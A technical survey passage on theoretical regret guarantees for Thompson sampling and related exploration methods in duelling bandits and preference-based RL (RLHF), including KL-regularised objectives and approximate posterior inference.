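A bound with an exponent of 1 or more guarantees nothing. The factor $\kappa^2$ in the second row comes from Kayal and colleagues' reading of that bound, and $\kappa^2$ is about 485 million for utilities between $-5$ and 5. The bound in the bottom row has the same order as the best possible regret with numerical scores. With a Matérn kernel, Kayal and colleagues' method needs about $\varepsilon^{-2-d/\nu}$ comparisons to find an action that the best one beats with a probability of at most $1/2 + \varepsilon$. This matches the lower bound that Scarlett and colleagues proved for scores, but Kayal and colleagues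 present the match as informal because the lower bound assumes normal noise.

### Asking about closely matched pairs

Kayal and colleagues' algorithm works by eliminating actions and never draws a utility function at random. It divides the horizon into a few stages and keeps a set of actions that might still be the best. Within a stage, it always queries the pair of remaining actions whose utility difference is most uncertain. At the end of the stage, it fits a utility function to that stage's comparisons and drops every action that is almost certainly worse than another remaining action.

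The first stage has $\sqrt T$ comparisons, and a stage that follows one of length $N$ has $\sqrt{NT}$. With 10,000 rounds, the stages have 100, 1,000, 3,163, 5,625 and 112 comparisons. These lengths keep the cost of each stage about equal. After $N$ comparisons, the remaining error is of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T/N}$, so the next stage costs about

$$\sqrt{NT}\times\sqrt{\gamma_T/N} = \sqrt{T\gamma_T}.$$

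The number of stages grows only as $\ln\ln T$, so the total is of the same order up to a small factor.

The uncertainty about a pair depends only on which pairs the learner has asked about, so the method's questions within a stage don't depend on the answers. This makes a much narrower confidence interval valid and avoids the extra $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ in Pásztor and colleagues' bound. When each question depends on earlier answers, as in Thompson sampling, the known intervals are wider by a factor of about $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$.

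The constant $\kappa$ disappears because the actions that survive the first stage have similar utilities, which makes comparisons between them informative. From the second stage on, Kayal and colleagues can replace $\kappa$ with 6, which corresponds to utilities that differ by at most 1.32, so the better action wins at most 79% of the time. The first stage still includes lopsided comparisons, but it is so short that they add at most $\tfrac12\sqrt T$ to the regret measured in win probabilities.

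However, the theorem holds only when $T$ is large enough, and how large still depends on $\kappa$. The first stage needs narrow confidence intervals to leave only close matches, and a rough calculation from the interval formulas suggests that this takes a multiple of $\kappa^2$ comparisons. Since the first stage has only $\sqrt T$ comparisons, $T$ must be of order $\kappa^4$. That is about 8,000 when utilities span $-1$ to 1, but more than $10^{17}$ when they span $-5$ to 5. The elimination method may work well at much shorter horizons, but its guarantee does not cover them.

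In Kayal and colleagues' experiments, their method had lower regret than Pásztor and colleagues' on every problem. One problem used Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants, with comparisons simulated from users' ratings.

### Thompson sampling with two draws

Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026) give the closest Thompson-style result in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*. In each round, their algorithm fits the utility differences as Pásztor and colleagues do. It then draws two functions of a pair, $\tilde h_1(x,x')$ and $\tilde h_2(x,x')$, independently from a GP centred on the fit, with a widened duelling-kernel covariance. It fixes any reference point $x_0$, picks the action that maximises $\tilde h_1(x,x_0)$ and the one that maximises $\tilde h_2(x,x_0)$, and asks a rater to compare them.

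The choice of reference point $x_0$ does not affect which action maximises a draw. Lazzaro and colleagues prove that every draw has the form $\tilde f(x)-\tilde f(x')$ for some utility function $\tilde f$, so changing the reference point only adds a constant, and maximising the draw is the same as maximising $\tilde f$. An upper confidence bound on a difference does not separate in this way, and its maximiser depends on the reference point. UCB methods for comparisons therefore have to treat the two actions differently or search over pairs.

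For a fixed utility function with bounded kernel norm, the regret is, with high probability, at most of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. This matches Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound for GP-TS with numerical scores, so by this measure Thompson sampling loses nothing by learning from comparisons. The bound is still a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ larger than Kayal and colleagues' bound for their elimination method, which no published Thompson-style method appears to match.

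Nor does the algorithm escape $\kappa$. The theorem multiplies the standard deviation of the draws by

$$\beta_t = 4B + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\lambda}\Big(\gamma_t+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)},$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the penalty on the norm. With $B = 5$, $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma_t = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the factor is about 1,490 if utilities span the full range from $-5$ to 5. The first draws would then produce utility differences in the thousands, although true differences never exceed 10, so the early choices would be close to random. In Chowdhury and Gopalan's version for scores, a comparable setting widened the draws by a factor of 6.3.

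Over short horizons, the methods rank differently in experiments than in theory. Lazzaro and colleagues tested their method for 300 rounds on a one-dimensional function with many local peaks. They then tested it for 800 rounds on 63 catalysts made from silver, gold and zinc, using comparisons simulated from measured hydrogen yields. In both tests, it had much lower cumulative regret than the elimination method, which explores heavily at first, and was competitive with Pásztor and colleagues' method.

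Over the same number of rounds, GP-TS with numerical scores had much lower regret than any method that learned from comparisons. Lazzaro and colleagues then gave both kinds of learner the same budget and made each score cost one, three, five or seven times as much as a comparison. When scores were expensive enough, the learner that used comparisons found better catalysts.

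## What has been proved about Thompson sampling for RLHF itself?

In full reinforcement learning, unlike in a duelling bandit, an action changes the situation in which the learner makes its next choice, and the rater judges a whole sequence of choices with a single answer instead of judging each choice immediately. Theorists have proved regret bounds of order $\sqrt T$ for Thompson sampling in this setting, but the bounds often include factors so large that they are uninformative at realistic numbers of comparisons. For the objective that developers use to train language models, the strongest results are for a simpler method that adds no exploration.

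### From single choices to trajectories

The standard model is the Markov decision process. An episode has $H$ steps. At each step the learner sees a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory $\tau$. A policy $\pi$ gives the action for each state, and its value $V(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of the trajectories it produces. In each round the learner runs two policies, $\pi_t$ and $\pi_t'$, and the rater compares the two trajectories. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first wins with probability

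$$s\big(r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big), \qquad r(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h).$$

Regret adds up $2V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_t)-V(\pi_t')$ over the rounds, although some papers halve it.

The learner now has to find out where its actions lead as well as what they are worth. It also faces a credit assignment problem, because a rater who prefers one ten-step trajectory to another doesn't say which steps were good.

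Longer trajectories can also make comparisons less informative. In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2024) let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so the total rewards of two $H$-step trajectories can differ by up to $H$. The constant $\kappa$ from the duelling bandit bounds is then $2+e^H+e^{-H}$, which is 22,028 for 10 steps and about 485 million for 20. This growth comes from the wider range of total rewards, so if every total lies between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ is 5.1 however long the trajectories are.

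When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a short piece of text. The next state is the same text with that token added, so there are no transitions to learn. Theorists can therefore treat the prompt as a context and the whole answer as one action. The problem is then a contextual bandit, and the duelling bounds apply. In a conversation of several turns, transitions become uncertain because the learner cannot know how the user will reply.

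### The first guarantee

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first regret guarantee for this problem. Their algorithm learns the transitions by counting how often each action leads to each state. It learns a reward for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs by Bayesian linear regression on the differences in how often the compared trajectories visit each pair. In each round it independently draws two models of the transitions and rewards, finds the best policy for each, and runs both policies.

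The usual proofs for linear bandits do not work here. They rely on every costly action also being informative, but two poor trajectories that are nearly identical cost full regret and reveal almost nothing. Novoseller and colleagues therefore used Russo and Van Roy's information ratio. They showed that it is at most $SA/2$ in the limit. There are at most $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies, so the entropy of the best one is at most $SH\ln A$. Together these give Bayesian regret at a rate of

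$$S\sqrt{2AT\ln A},$$

where $T$ counts individual actions instead of rounds.

The result is only asymptotic, because the proof needs the sampled transitions and the distribution of the opposing policy to have converged, so it gives no regret bound for any particular $T$. The proof also assumes that the probability of winning is 1/2 plus the difference in total reward, which removes $\kappa$ from the problem. In three simulated tasks, the algorithm was competitive with posterior sampling from numerical rewards. It often did best with Gaussian-process models of reward, which the theorem does not cover.

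### Thompson sampling that decides when to ask

Wu and Sun proved a bound for finite horizons and also limited the number of questions. Their Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS) starts with priors over transitions and reward functions. Each round has five steps:

1. Update the posterior over transitions from the trajectories seen so far, and the posterior over reward functions from the comparisons made so far.
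2. Draw one set of transitions and one reward function $r_t$.
3. Compute the policy $\pi_t$ that is best under the draw. As its opponent, take the previous round's policy, $\pi_{t-1}$.
4. Run both policies to get trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$.
5. Take two further independent draws of the reward function, $r$ and $r'$, and calculate the average of $|(r(\tau)-r(\tau'))-(r'(\tau)-r'(\tau'))|$ over such draws. Ask the rater only if this expected disagreement exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$.

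Suppose a robot can take a long route that avoids people or a short one that passes close to them, and it knows exactly where each leads. Two reward functions are equally likely. The long route is worth 1 more in total under the first, and the short route is worth 1 more under the second. The robot took the short route last time and now draws the first reward function, so it compares the long route with the short one. Two independent draws disagree about which route is better with probability 1/2, and their values for the difference are then 2 apart, so the expected disagreement is 1. This exceeds $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the robot asks for feedback.

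If the rater prefers the long route, the probability of the first reward function rises from 50% to 73%. If the robot then draws that function again, it compares the long route with itself, so it doesn't ask the rater. If it draws the other function, the expected disagreement is $4\times0.73\times0.27\approx0.79$, and it asks again. Once the long route is four votes ahead, the first function has a probability of 98.2% and the expected disagreement is 0.071, so the robot stops asking permanently.

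From then on the posterior is frozen. In each round, the robot draws the wrong reward function with a probability of 3.5%, averaged over which of the two is true. The two policies together therefore lose 0.071 per round, exactly the disagreement that the robot left unresolved. This permanent loss is the first term in Wu and Sun's bound on Bayesian regret, which, up to logarithms, is

$$T\varepsilon + H^2 d_P\sqrt{T\,\iota_P} + \kappa\, d_R\sqrt{T\,\iota_R}.$$

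Here $\iota_P$ and $\iota_R$ are the logarithms of the effective numbers of candidate transition models and reward functions, and $d_P$ and $d_R$ are their eluder dimensions. A new input depends on earlier ones if any two candidates whose differences on the earlier inputs sum to at most $\varepsilon'$ also differ by at most $\varepsilon'$ on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\varepsilon'$ above a set resolution, no input depends on its predecessors. For functions that are linear in $d$ features, it is about $d$.

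Using the previous policy as the opponent also helps the proof. By probability matching, the best value under the draw has the same average as the true best value. The draw also gives the previous policy the right value on average, because that policy was chosen before the draw. If the transitions are known, the expected regret of $\pi_t$ is therefore the average of

$$\big[V_{r_t}(\pi_t)-V_{r_t}(\pi_{t-1})\big]-\big[V_{r^*}(\pi_t)-V_{r^*}(\pi_{t-1})\big],$$

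where the subscript gives the reward function used to calculate the value and $r^*$ is the true one. The expression contains only errors about differences in reward, which are the errors that comparisons can correct.

Setting $\varepsilon = T^{-b}$, with $b$ at most 1/2, gives regret of order $T^{1-b}$ with about $T^{2b}$ questions. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, $b=1/2$ gives regret of 1,000 with a million questions, while $b=1/4$ gives regret of about 32,000 with only 1,000 questions. A lower bound by Ayush Sekhari and co-authors shows that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general.

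The factor $\kappa$ is a much bigger problem. With ten steps, even if $d_R$ and $\iota_R$ were both 1, the last term of the bound would fall below the largest possible regret only after about 1.2 million rounds. By comparison, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, used 30,000 instances of human feedback, according to Wu and Sun.

For a fixed reward function, they analysed a different randomised method, which assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. It adds normal noise to the fitted reward, with a standard deviation inflated by about $\sqrt{d(\kappa+B^2)}$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the reward parameter, and adds more noise when computing future values. This was the first method with both sublinear worst-case regret and a practical (polynomial) running time, but one term of the bound is proportional to $d^{17/2}H^{11/2}$. With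 ten features and ten steps ($d = H = 10$), that factor is $10^{14}$, so the bound gives no useful limit on regret for the first five trillion rounds.

### Sampling action values

In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) sample a function $f_h(s,a)$ instead of transitions or rewards. This function estimates the total reward from step $h$ onwards if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The true function satisfies the Bellman equation, meaning that its value equals the immediate reward plus the expected best value at the next step. For any other candidate, the two sides of the equation differ by an amount called the Bellman residual.

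The Bellman eluder dimension measures how often a candidate's average residual can be large on a new distribution after being small on the earlier ones. These are probability distributions over states and actions, such as those that different policies produce. A new distribution is independent of the earlier ones at level $\varepsilon'$ if some candidate has an average residual above $\varepsilon'$ on it, while the squares of that candidate's average residuals on the earlier ones sum to at most $\varepsilon'^2$. The dimension $d$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every distribution is independent of its predecessors at some level $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, maximised over the $H$ steps.

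Feng and Fu's algorithm draws a candidate from the posterior, follows its best policy and compares that policy with the previous one. Its Bayesian regret bound is of order $H\kappa\sqrt{dT}$, multiplied by the square root of the logarithm of the effective number of candidates. This number can be large because the proof enlarges the original class of functions to include every average that a posterior might produce. Even a finite class can become so rich that the bound grows linearly in $T$. Linear classes remain manageable, but Feng and Fu leave open which other classes do.

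Two other steps look doubtful. The theorem takes the transitions as known. Feng and Fu remark that estimating them by counting would add nothing important, but their error estimate covers all states and actions at once, and counting cannot be that accurate for states the learner seldom visits. They also give $\kappa=2$ for the Bradley–Terry model, but there $\kappa$ is at least 4 and grows exponentially with the range of total rewards.

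### Recommending a single policy

Developers often care only about the policy they finally release, so Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) bound Bayesian simple regret in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*. In each of $K$ episodes, their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, draws two models of rewards and transitions and compares each model's best policy. At the end it recommends the best policy under the most probable model.

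The learner can start from $N$ comparisons that an imperfect rater made earlier. The rater's idea of the reward parameter is wrong by a normal error with standard deviation $1/\lambda$ in each component. A second number, $\beta$, sets how consistently the rater follows that idea: at $\beta=0$ the choices are random. With high probability, simple regret is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2\,S^2AH^3}{K}}, \qquad \delta_2 = 2e^{-N(1+\gamma)^2}+e^{-N(1-\gamma)^3/4},$$

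up to logarithms, where $\gamma$ bounds the rater's error rate.

The earlier data seem to improve the bound by an implausible amount. With 6 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and $\delta_2=1$, which treats the earlier data as worthless, the full bound at 85% confidence is 11.2, more than the largest possible loss of 10. With 100 earlier comparisons and an error rate of 10%, it falls to 0.0012. The formula for the bound contains no measure of which trajectories the rater saw, yet comparisons that never include the best actions cannot reveal them. Agnihotri and colleagues say that poor coverage should worsen the bound through $\gamma$, but their formula for $\gamma$ has no term for coverage. As printed, the formula also makes $\gamma$ decrease as $\lambda$ falls, which would mean that less knowledgeable raters make fewer mistakes. A minus sign in the exponent should probably be a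 plus.

### Smaller factors and batches of questions

The best worst-case bound among these methods comes from Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that reward is linear in $d$ features but allow any transitions. Their algorithm fits the reward parameter to the comparisons, draws a parameter from an inflated normal distribution around the fit, and passes it to a separate reinforcement learning routine that returns a nearly optimal policy. The rater compares a trajectory from that policy with one from the previous policy. With high probability, regret is at most of order

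$$\sqrt{\kappa\,d^3\,T},$$

up to logarithms. The factor $d^{3/2}$ is the one familiar from inflated Thompson sampling in linear bandits. For $d=100$ it is 1,000, where Wu and Sun's leading term has $d^3$, or a million. The newer theorem obtains this partly by leaving the hard planning problem to the routine, which has to come within $1/\sqrt T$ of the optimum for any reward parameter it receives. In their experiments, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used PPO, a standard method of training policies, which need not come that close.

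A second version centres the draws on zero instead of the fitted parameter. It only explores, so its regret may grow linearly, but the policy it finally recommends is within about $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$ of the best.

Waiting for a person to answer one question per round is impractical. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore also let the algorithm collect trajectories until a measure of their information content has grown by a factor of $1+C$, then select the most informative pairs and send them to raters together. This multiplies the regret bound by only $\sqrt{1+C}$, and the number of batches grows as $d\ln T$. With $C=1$, $d=10$ features and typical values for the other constants, $T=10{,}000$ rounds need fewer than 200 batches.

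### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

All these theorems use ordinary regret, but developers who train language models usually maximise a different objective. It subtracts a penalty when the policy $\pi$ moves away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, the model before RLHF:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(a)] - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the second term is zero when the policies are identical, and a larger $\eta$ weakens the penalty. For each prompt, the best policy $\pi^*_\eta$ gives each answer $a$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta f(a)}$.

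The best policy is therefore randomised. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and their utilities are 1 and 0. With $\eta=1$, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. A learner that always gives the better answer scores 0.307 on this objective, compared with 0.620 for $\pi^*_\eta$. Its KL-regularised regret is therefore 0.313 in every round. By the ordinary measure, that learner has no regret, while $\pi^*_\eta$ has regret of 0.27 per round.

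Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, writes the new regret of a learned policy as

$$J(\pi^*_\eta)-J(\pi) = \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\eta).$$

Small mistakes therefore add very little regret. If the learner misjudges the difference in utility between the two answers by a small amount $e$, the regret is about $\eta\,p(1-p)\,e^2/2$, where $p$ is the probability of the better answer under $\pi^*_\eta$. An error of 0.1 adds 0.001 here, and an error of 0.01 adds a hundredth of that. After $t$ informative comparisons the squared error is typically proportional to $1/t$, so the total regret over $T$ rounds grows only as $\ln T$.

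Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved a logarithmic bound of this kind for an algorithm that favours optimistic reward estimates. The bound is proportional to $\eta$ and to a measure of the complexity of the reward functions.

### Is extra exploration needed?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, showed that the optimism is unnecessary. Their algorithm fits a reward function to the comparisons, adopts the policy that is optimal for that fit, and compares one answer from this policy with one from the reference policy. Its regret still grows as $\ln T$, even though it doesn't sample from a posterior or add a bonus.

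The method is greedy only in that it treats its current estimate as correct. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy it might adopt gives each answer at least $e^{-\eta}$ times its probability under the reference policy, so it cannot stop sampling an answer after a few unlucky comparisons, as the greedy bandit learner can stop pulling an arm. Wu and colleagues also proved a logarithmic bound for preferences that no utility function describes, including cyclic ones. For these preferences, they measure a policy by how well it does against its toughest opponent, with the penalty applied to both policies.

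The theorem's bound includes a factor of $e^\eta$. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, report that the best penalty weights for InstructGPT, which correspond to $1/\eta$, were around 0.01 and 0.02. At 0.02, $\eta$ is 50 and $e^\eta$ is about $5\times10^{21}$. The theorem explains why greedy sampling can work under a strong penalty, but its bound is useless at weights this small.

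Kang obtains even slower regret growth by changing what counts as a loss. In each round, this measure counts only the regret of the answer that the fitted reward function ranks highest, and ignores the answers shown to raters. The total then stays bounded however long learning continues. The theorem requires the best answer to beat every alternative by some minimum margin under every reward function the learner considers. The chance that the learner ranks a wrong answer first then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and these chances have a finite sum. This does not conflict with the logarithmic lower bound of Lai and Robbins, because their regret includes the loss from every inferior arm the learner tries, while Kang's measure is a sum of simple regrets and leaves out losses from exploration.

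Thompson sampling may therefore be unnecessary when the reference model gives good answers reasonably often and the penalty is strong. As the penalty weakens, the objective approaches ordinary reward, and the guarantee for greedy sampling disappears. None of the posterior-sampling theorems above covers the KL-regularised objective, so they do not show that Thompson sampling would do better there.

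### When optimism asks the wrong questions

Li and Yan proved that some established exploration methods can perform very badly on this objective. The first, VPO, draws both answers from its current policy and favours reward functions that imply a large improvement over a fixed comparison policy.

The example has three answers with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a comparison policy that mostly gives the best answer. With probability 4/9, the first question does not include the best answer. The data then contain no information about that answer, and the most optimistic reward function gives it the lowest possible score, because that maximises the estimated improvement over the comparison policy. The resulting policy gives the best answer with probability at most $1/(2+e^{\eta r_{\max}})$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest utility the learner considers possible. So the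 learner keeps drawing only the two poor answers. With probability at least 16%, it loses at least 1/2 in every round after the first, up to round $\tfrac12e^{\eta r_{\max}}$. For $\eta r_{\max}=20$, that is about 243 million rounds.

Two other methods, XPO and SELM, effectively compare an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. If the reference policy nearly always gives a terrible answer, raters nearly always reject it, so the learner does not find out which of two good answers is better. Li and Yan show that this can also last for exponentially many rounds.

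Neither result applies to posterior sampling. In the first example, a Thompson learner with independent uniform priors would draw a value for the untried answer from the full prior. This value would be the highest about a third of the time at first, and about half the time once the other two were known to be equal, so the learner would try the best answer within a few rounds. The second problem comes from the choice of opponent, so it would also affect Thompson sampling if the learner always compared its choice with a poor reference answer. Using two independent draws, or a comparison with the previous policy, would avoid this by comparing the two good answers with each other.

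Li and Yan's own method also compares the current policy with the previous one, but it uses an optimistic reward estimate instead of a random draw. For a bandit without prompts, its regret is of order $T^{(1+\eta)/(1+2\eta)}$. The exponent is 0.67 for $\eta=1$ and 0.505 for $\eta=50$. This growth is much faster than logarithmic, but the other factors are polynomial, provided the reference policy does not conflict too strongly with what people prefer. They conjecture that exponential factors can be avoided only if regret grows faster than logarithmically, as it does here.

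### What the theorems assume

The guarantees rest on similar assumptions about the choices, the reward, the computation and the rater.

| Result | Model of choices | True reward | Steps assumed exact or nearly exact | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novoseller and colleagues | Linear in the reward difference | Fixed value for each state and action | Posterior draws, best policy | One fixed utility |
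| Wu and Sun, PbTS | Known curve, such as Bradley–Terry | Drawn from the learner's prior | Posterior draws, best policy | One fixed utility |
| Wu and Sun, worst case | Known curve | Linear in known features, as are transitions | Fit to the comparisons | One fixed utility |
| Feng and Fu | Known curve | Action values inside a class closed under the Bellman equation | Posterior draws, best policy, known transitions | One fixed utility |
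| Agnihotri and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | Linear in known features | Posterior updates, best policy | Fixed and imperfect, with known competence |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Bradley–Terry | Linear in known features | Fit, policy within $1/\sqrt T$ of the best | One fixed utility |
| Wu and colleagues, greedy | Bradley–Terry or any fixed win probabilities | Inside the class considered | Fit, best regularised policy | Fixed preferences |

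## Do the guarantees survive when the posterior is only approximated?

Most of the posterior-sampling theorems for RLHF assume exact draws from the posterior, which nobody can make when the reward model is a neural network. Regret can stay sublinear with approximate draws, but the approximation must not leave out possibilities that are still plausible or keep drawing ones that the data have all but ruled out. For linear rewards, theorists have proved good bounds for several practical methods. The closest result for neural networks requires training them very differently from how developers train reward models.

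### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of a network's weights $\theta$ is the prior density times the probability of the observed data, divided by the integral of that product over all possible weights. For success counts or normal rewards, the integral has a formula, and a few numbers describe the whole posterior. For a neural network there is no formula, and numerical integration is infeasible because a grid with ten values per weight has $10^{100}$ points for 100 weights. Even a normal approximation is too big to store, since its covariance matrix has about $2.5\times10^{19}$ distinct entries for a network with seven billion weights.

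The simplest substitute is the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the most probable weights and matched to the posterior's curvature there. Huix, Zhang and Durmus (2023), in *Tight Regret and Complexity Bounds for Thompson Sampling via Langevin Monte Carlo*, point out that this approximation has no guarantee of quality and may fail for neural networks, whose posteriors can be far from normal. Variational inference takes a convenient family of distributions, often one that treats all weights as independent, and picks the member closest to the posterior. Langevin sampling moves the weights in small random steps that drift towards more probable values. Ensemble sampling trains several models on differently perturbed copies of the data and picks one at random in each round.

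Treating weights as independent can understate the uncertainty that should drive exploration. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of $-0.9$, because the data determine their sum fairly well but not their difference. The difference has a variance of 3.8. The usual variational approximation gives each weight a variance of $1-0.9^2 = 0.19$, so the difference gets a variance of only 0.38, a tenth of the true value.

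### How a small error causes linear regret

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether regret stays sublinear if the approximation $Q$ is always close to the posterior $\Pi$. They measured closeness by the $\alpha$-divergence,

$$D_\alpha(\Pi,Q) = \frac{1-\int \pi(\theta)^\alpha q(\theta)^{1-\alpha}\,d\theta}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\pi$ and $q$ are the two densities. At $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ the limits are the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$. For $\alpha\le0$ the divergence is large if $Q$ often draws things that are very improbable under the posterior, but it barely reacts if $Q$ leaves out something moderately plausible. For $\alpha\ge1$ it is the other way round.

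In one such example, arm 2 has an unknown expected reward, and arm 1's expected reward is either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower. The prior probability that arm 1 is better is 10%, regardless of arm 2's expected reward, so playing arm 2 gives no information about which arm is better. A Thompson learner that samples from the exact posterior plays arm 1 in about a tenth of the early rounds and soon learns which arm is better.

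Now let $Q$ be the posterior with every reward function that favours arm 1 removed. Its error is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi) = \ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$. The learner always plays arm 2, so it gets no data about arm 1. The posterior probability that arm 1 is better therefore stays at 10%, and the error stays at 0.105. If arm 1 is better, the learner loses 0.2 in every round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. Averaged over the prior, the loss is 200, and it still grows linearly in $T$. We can make the error as small as we like by raising the prior probability that arm 2 is better from 90% towards 100%.

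The same problem can arise by chance under an ordinary prior. Suppose again that the arm with a success rate of 0.6 starts with a run of failures while the other arm's posterior settles at 0.5. The probability that the first three tries all fail is 6.4%, and exact Thompson sampling then still tries the arm about once in 16 rounds. An approximation that removes the arm's posterior probability above 0.5 has an error of only $\ln(16/15) \approx 0.065$, but it never tries the arm again.

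For $\alpha>0$, the approximation can also fail when the learner already has all the data it needs. Suppose the posterior puts all its probability on arm 1 being better, but a learner sampling from $Q$ still picks arm 2 in 10% of rounds. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ is again $\ln(1/0.9)$, and regret is again linear.

These are worst cases, and Phan and colleagues say that low regret remains possible with a constant approximation error. For example, with independent arms, widening a normal posterior by a fixed factor leaves a constant error but only multiplies the regret by a constant.

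### When forced exploration helps

A simple remedy for the first kind of failure is to play a uniformly random arm with probability $p_t$ in round $t$ and otherwise use the approximation. The probabilities must tend to zero but have an infinite sum, as with $p_t = 1/t$. Phan and colleagues proved that regret is then sublinear for every $\alpha\le0$ and every constant error. The theorem covers a finite number of arms, with either normal rewards and independent normal priors or certain other standard reward distributions.

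In the proof, every arm gets played infinitely often, so the posterior converges on the best one. The approximation $Q$ must then converge on it too, because for $\alpha\le0$ the divergence grows without limit if $Q$ keeps picking an arm whose posterior probability of being best tends to zero. For example, with two arms and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ at most 1, $Q$ can pick the worse arm at most 9.5% of the time if that probability is one in a million, and at most 4.3% if it is one in a trillion. For $\alpha>0$ the divergence stays bounded even if $Q$ keeps picking such an arm, and forced exploration cannot help a learner that already has enough data.

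The theorem gives no rate, and the remedy may work slowly. With two arms and $p_t=1/t$, the learner makes only about ten forced plays in 10,000 rounds, about five per arm. With $p_t=1/\sqrt t$, which also meets the condition, it makes about 200.

In simulations with 50 correlated arms and 3,000 rounds, forced exploration lowered the regret of both an ensemble of five models and a variational approximation. Phan and colleagues also separated choosing arms from collecting data. The approximations did much better when exact Thompson sampling collected the data, but even exact posterior draws did about as badly as approximate ones when the approximations collected it. Most of the poor performance therefore came from data that the learner had failed to collect.

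### Accuracy in both directions

*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) rules out both failures by assuming that two $\alpha$-divergences between the exact and approximate posteriors, one with $\alpha>1$ and one with $\alpha<0$, are at most some finite $\epsilon$. Under this assumption, Thompson sampling with an inflated posterior keeps its worst-case regret rate of $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, however large $\epsilon$ is.

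The case $\alpha=2$ shows how this works. If $D_2(\Pi,Q)\le\epsilon$, then $\int \pi^2/q \le 1+2\epsilon$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for any set $A$ of parameters,

$$Q(A) \ge \frac{\Pi(A)^2}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

Let $A$ be the set of optimistic parameters, which has probability of about 16% under the inflated posterior. With $\epsilon=1$, the approximation $Q$ still draws from $A$ at least 0.8% of the time. The learner keeps exploring, but the guaranteed frequency is 19 times lower, and the main part of the regret bound grows by the same factor. In the two-armed example, $Q(A)$ was zero and the integral was infinite. The condition with $\alpha<0$ instead stops $Q$ from drawing far-off parameters too often.

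The constant can depend strongly on the number of features. Suppose $Q$ is a normal distribution with the right centre whose standard deviation is 10% too small in every direction. The integral $\int\pi^2/q$ is then 1.03 for one feature, 17 for 100 features and about $2\times10^{12}$ for 1,000. This growth is mostly a weakness of the bound, since draws that are 10% too narrow would hardly change the learner's behaviour. In simulations with up to 20 features, Huang and colleagues found that using an approximate covariance matrix that takes little computation had almost no effect on regret.

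### Langevin sampling

A Langevin sampler starts from some $\theta$ and repeats the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + h\,\nabla\ln\pi(\theta) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a vector of standard normal noise and $h$ a small step size. The integral in Bayes' rule drops out because it does not affect the gradient. With smaller and more numerous steps, the sampler comes closer to the posterior, so its error need not stay constant, as it may for a variational family that doesn't contain the posterior.

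Huix and colleagues applied this to a smoothed version of Zhang's Feel-Good method, which favours reward functions that predict high rewards. Let $\delta_t$ be the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and its target in round $t$. For linear rewards with at most $d$ actions per round, the sampling errors add at most about $\sqrt T\sum_t\delta_t$ to the regret. To keep the total regret at $d\sqrt T$, the average $\delta_t$ has to be of order $1/T$, or about 0.01% over 10,000 rounds.

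To reach this accuracy, plain Langevin sampling needs on the order of $dT^4$ evaluations of the model or its gradient. Adding a test that accepts or rejects each step reduces this to $dT^2$. With $d=10$ and $T=10{,}000$, these counts are $10^{17}$ and $10^9$, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also requires the distribution to be strongly log-concave, meaning that it has a single peak and its log density curves downwards everywhere, with a limit on how much the curvature varies.

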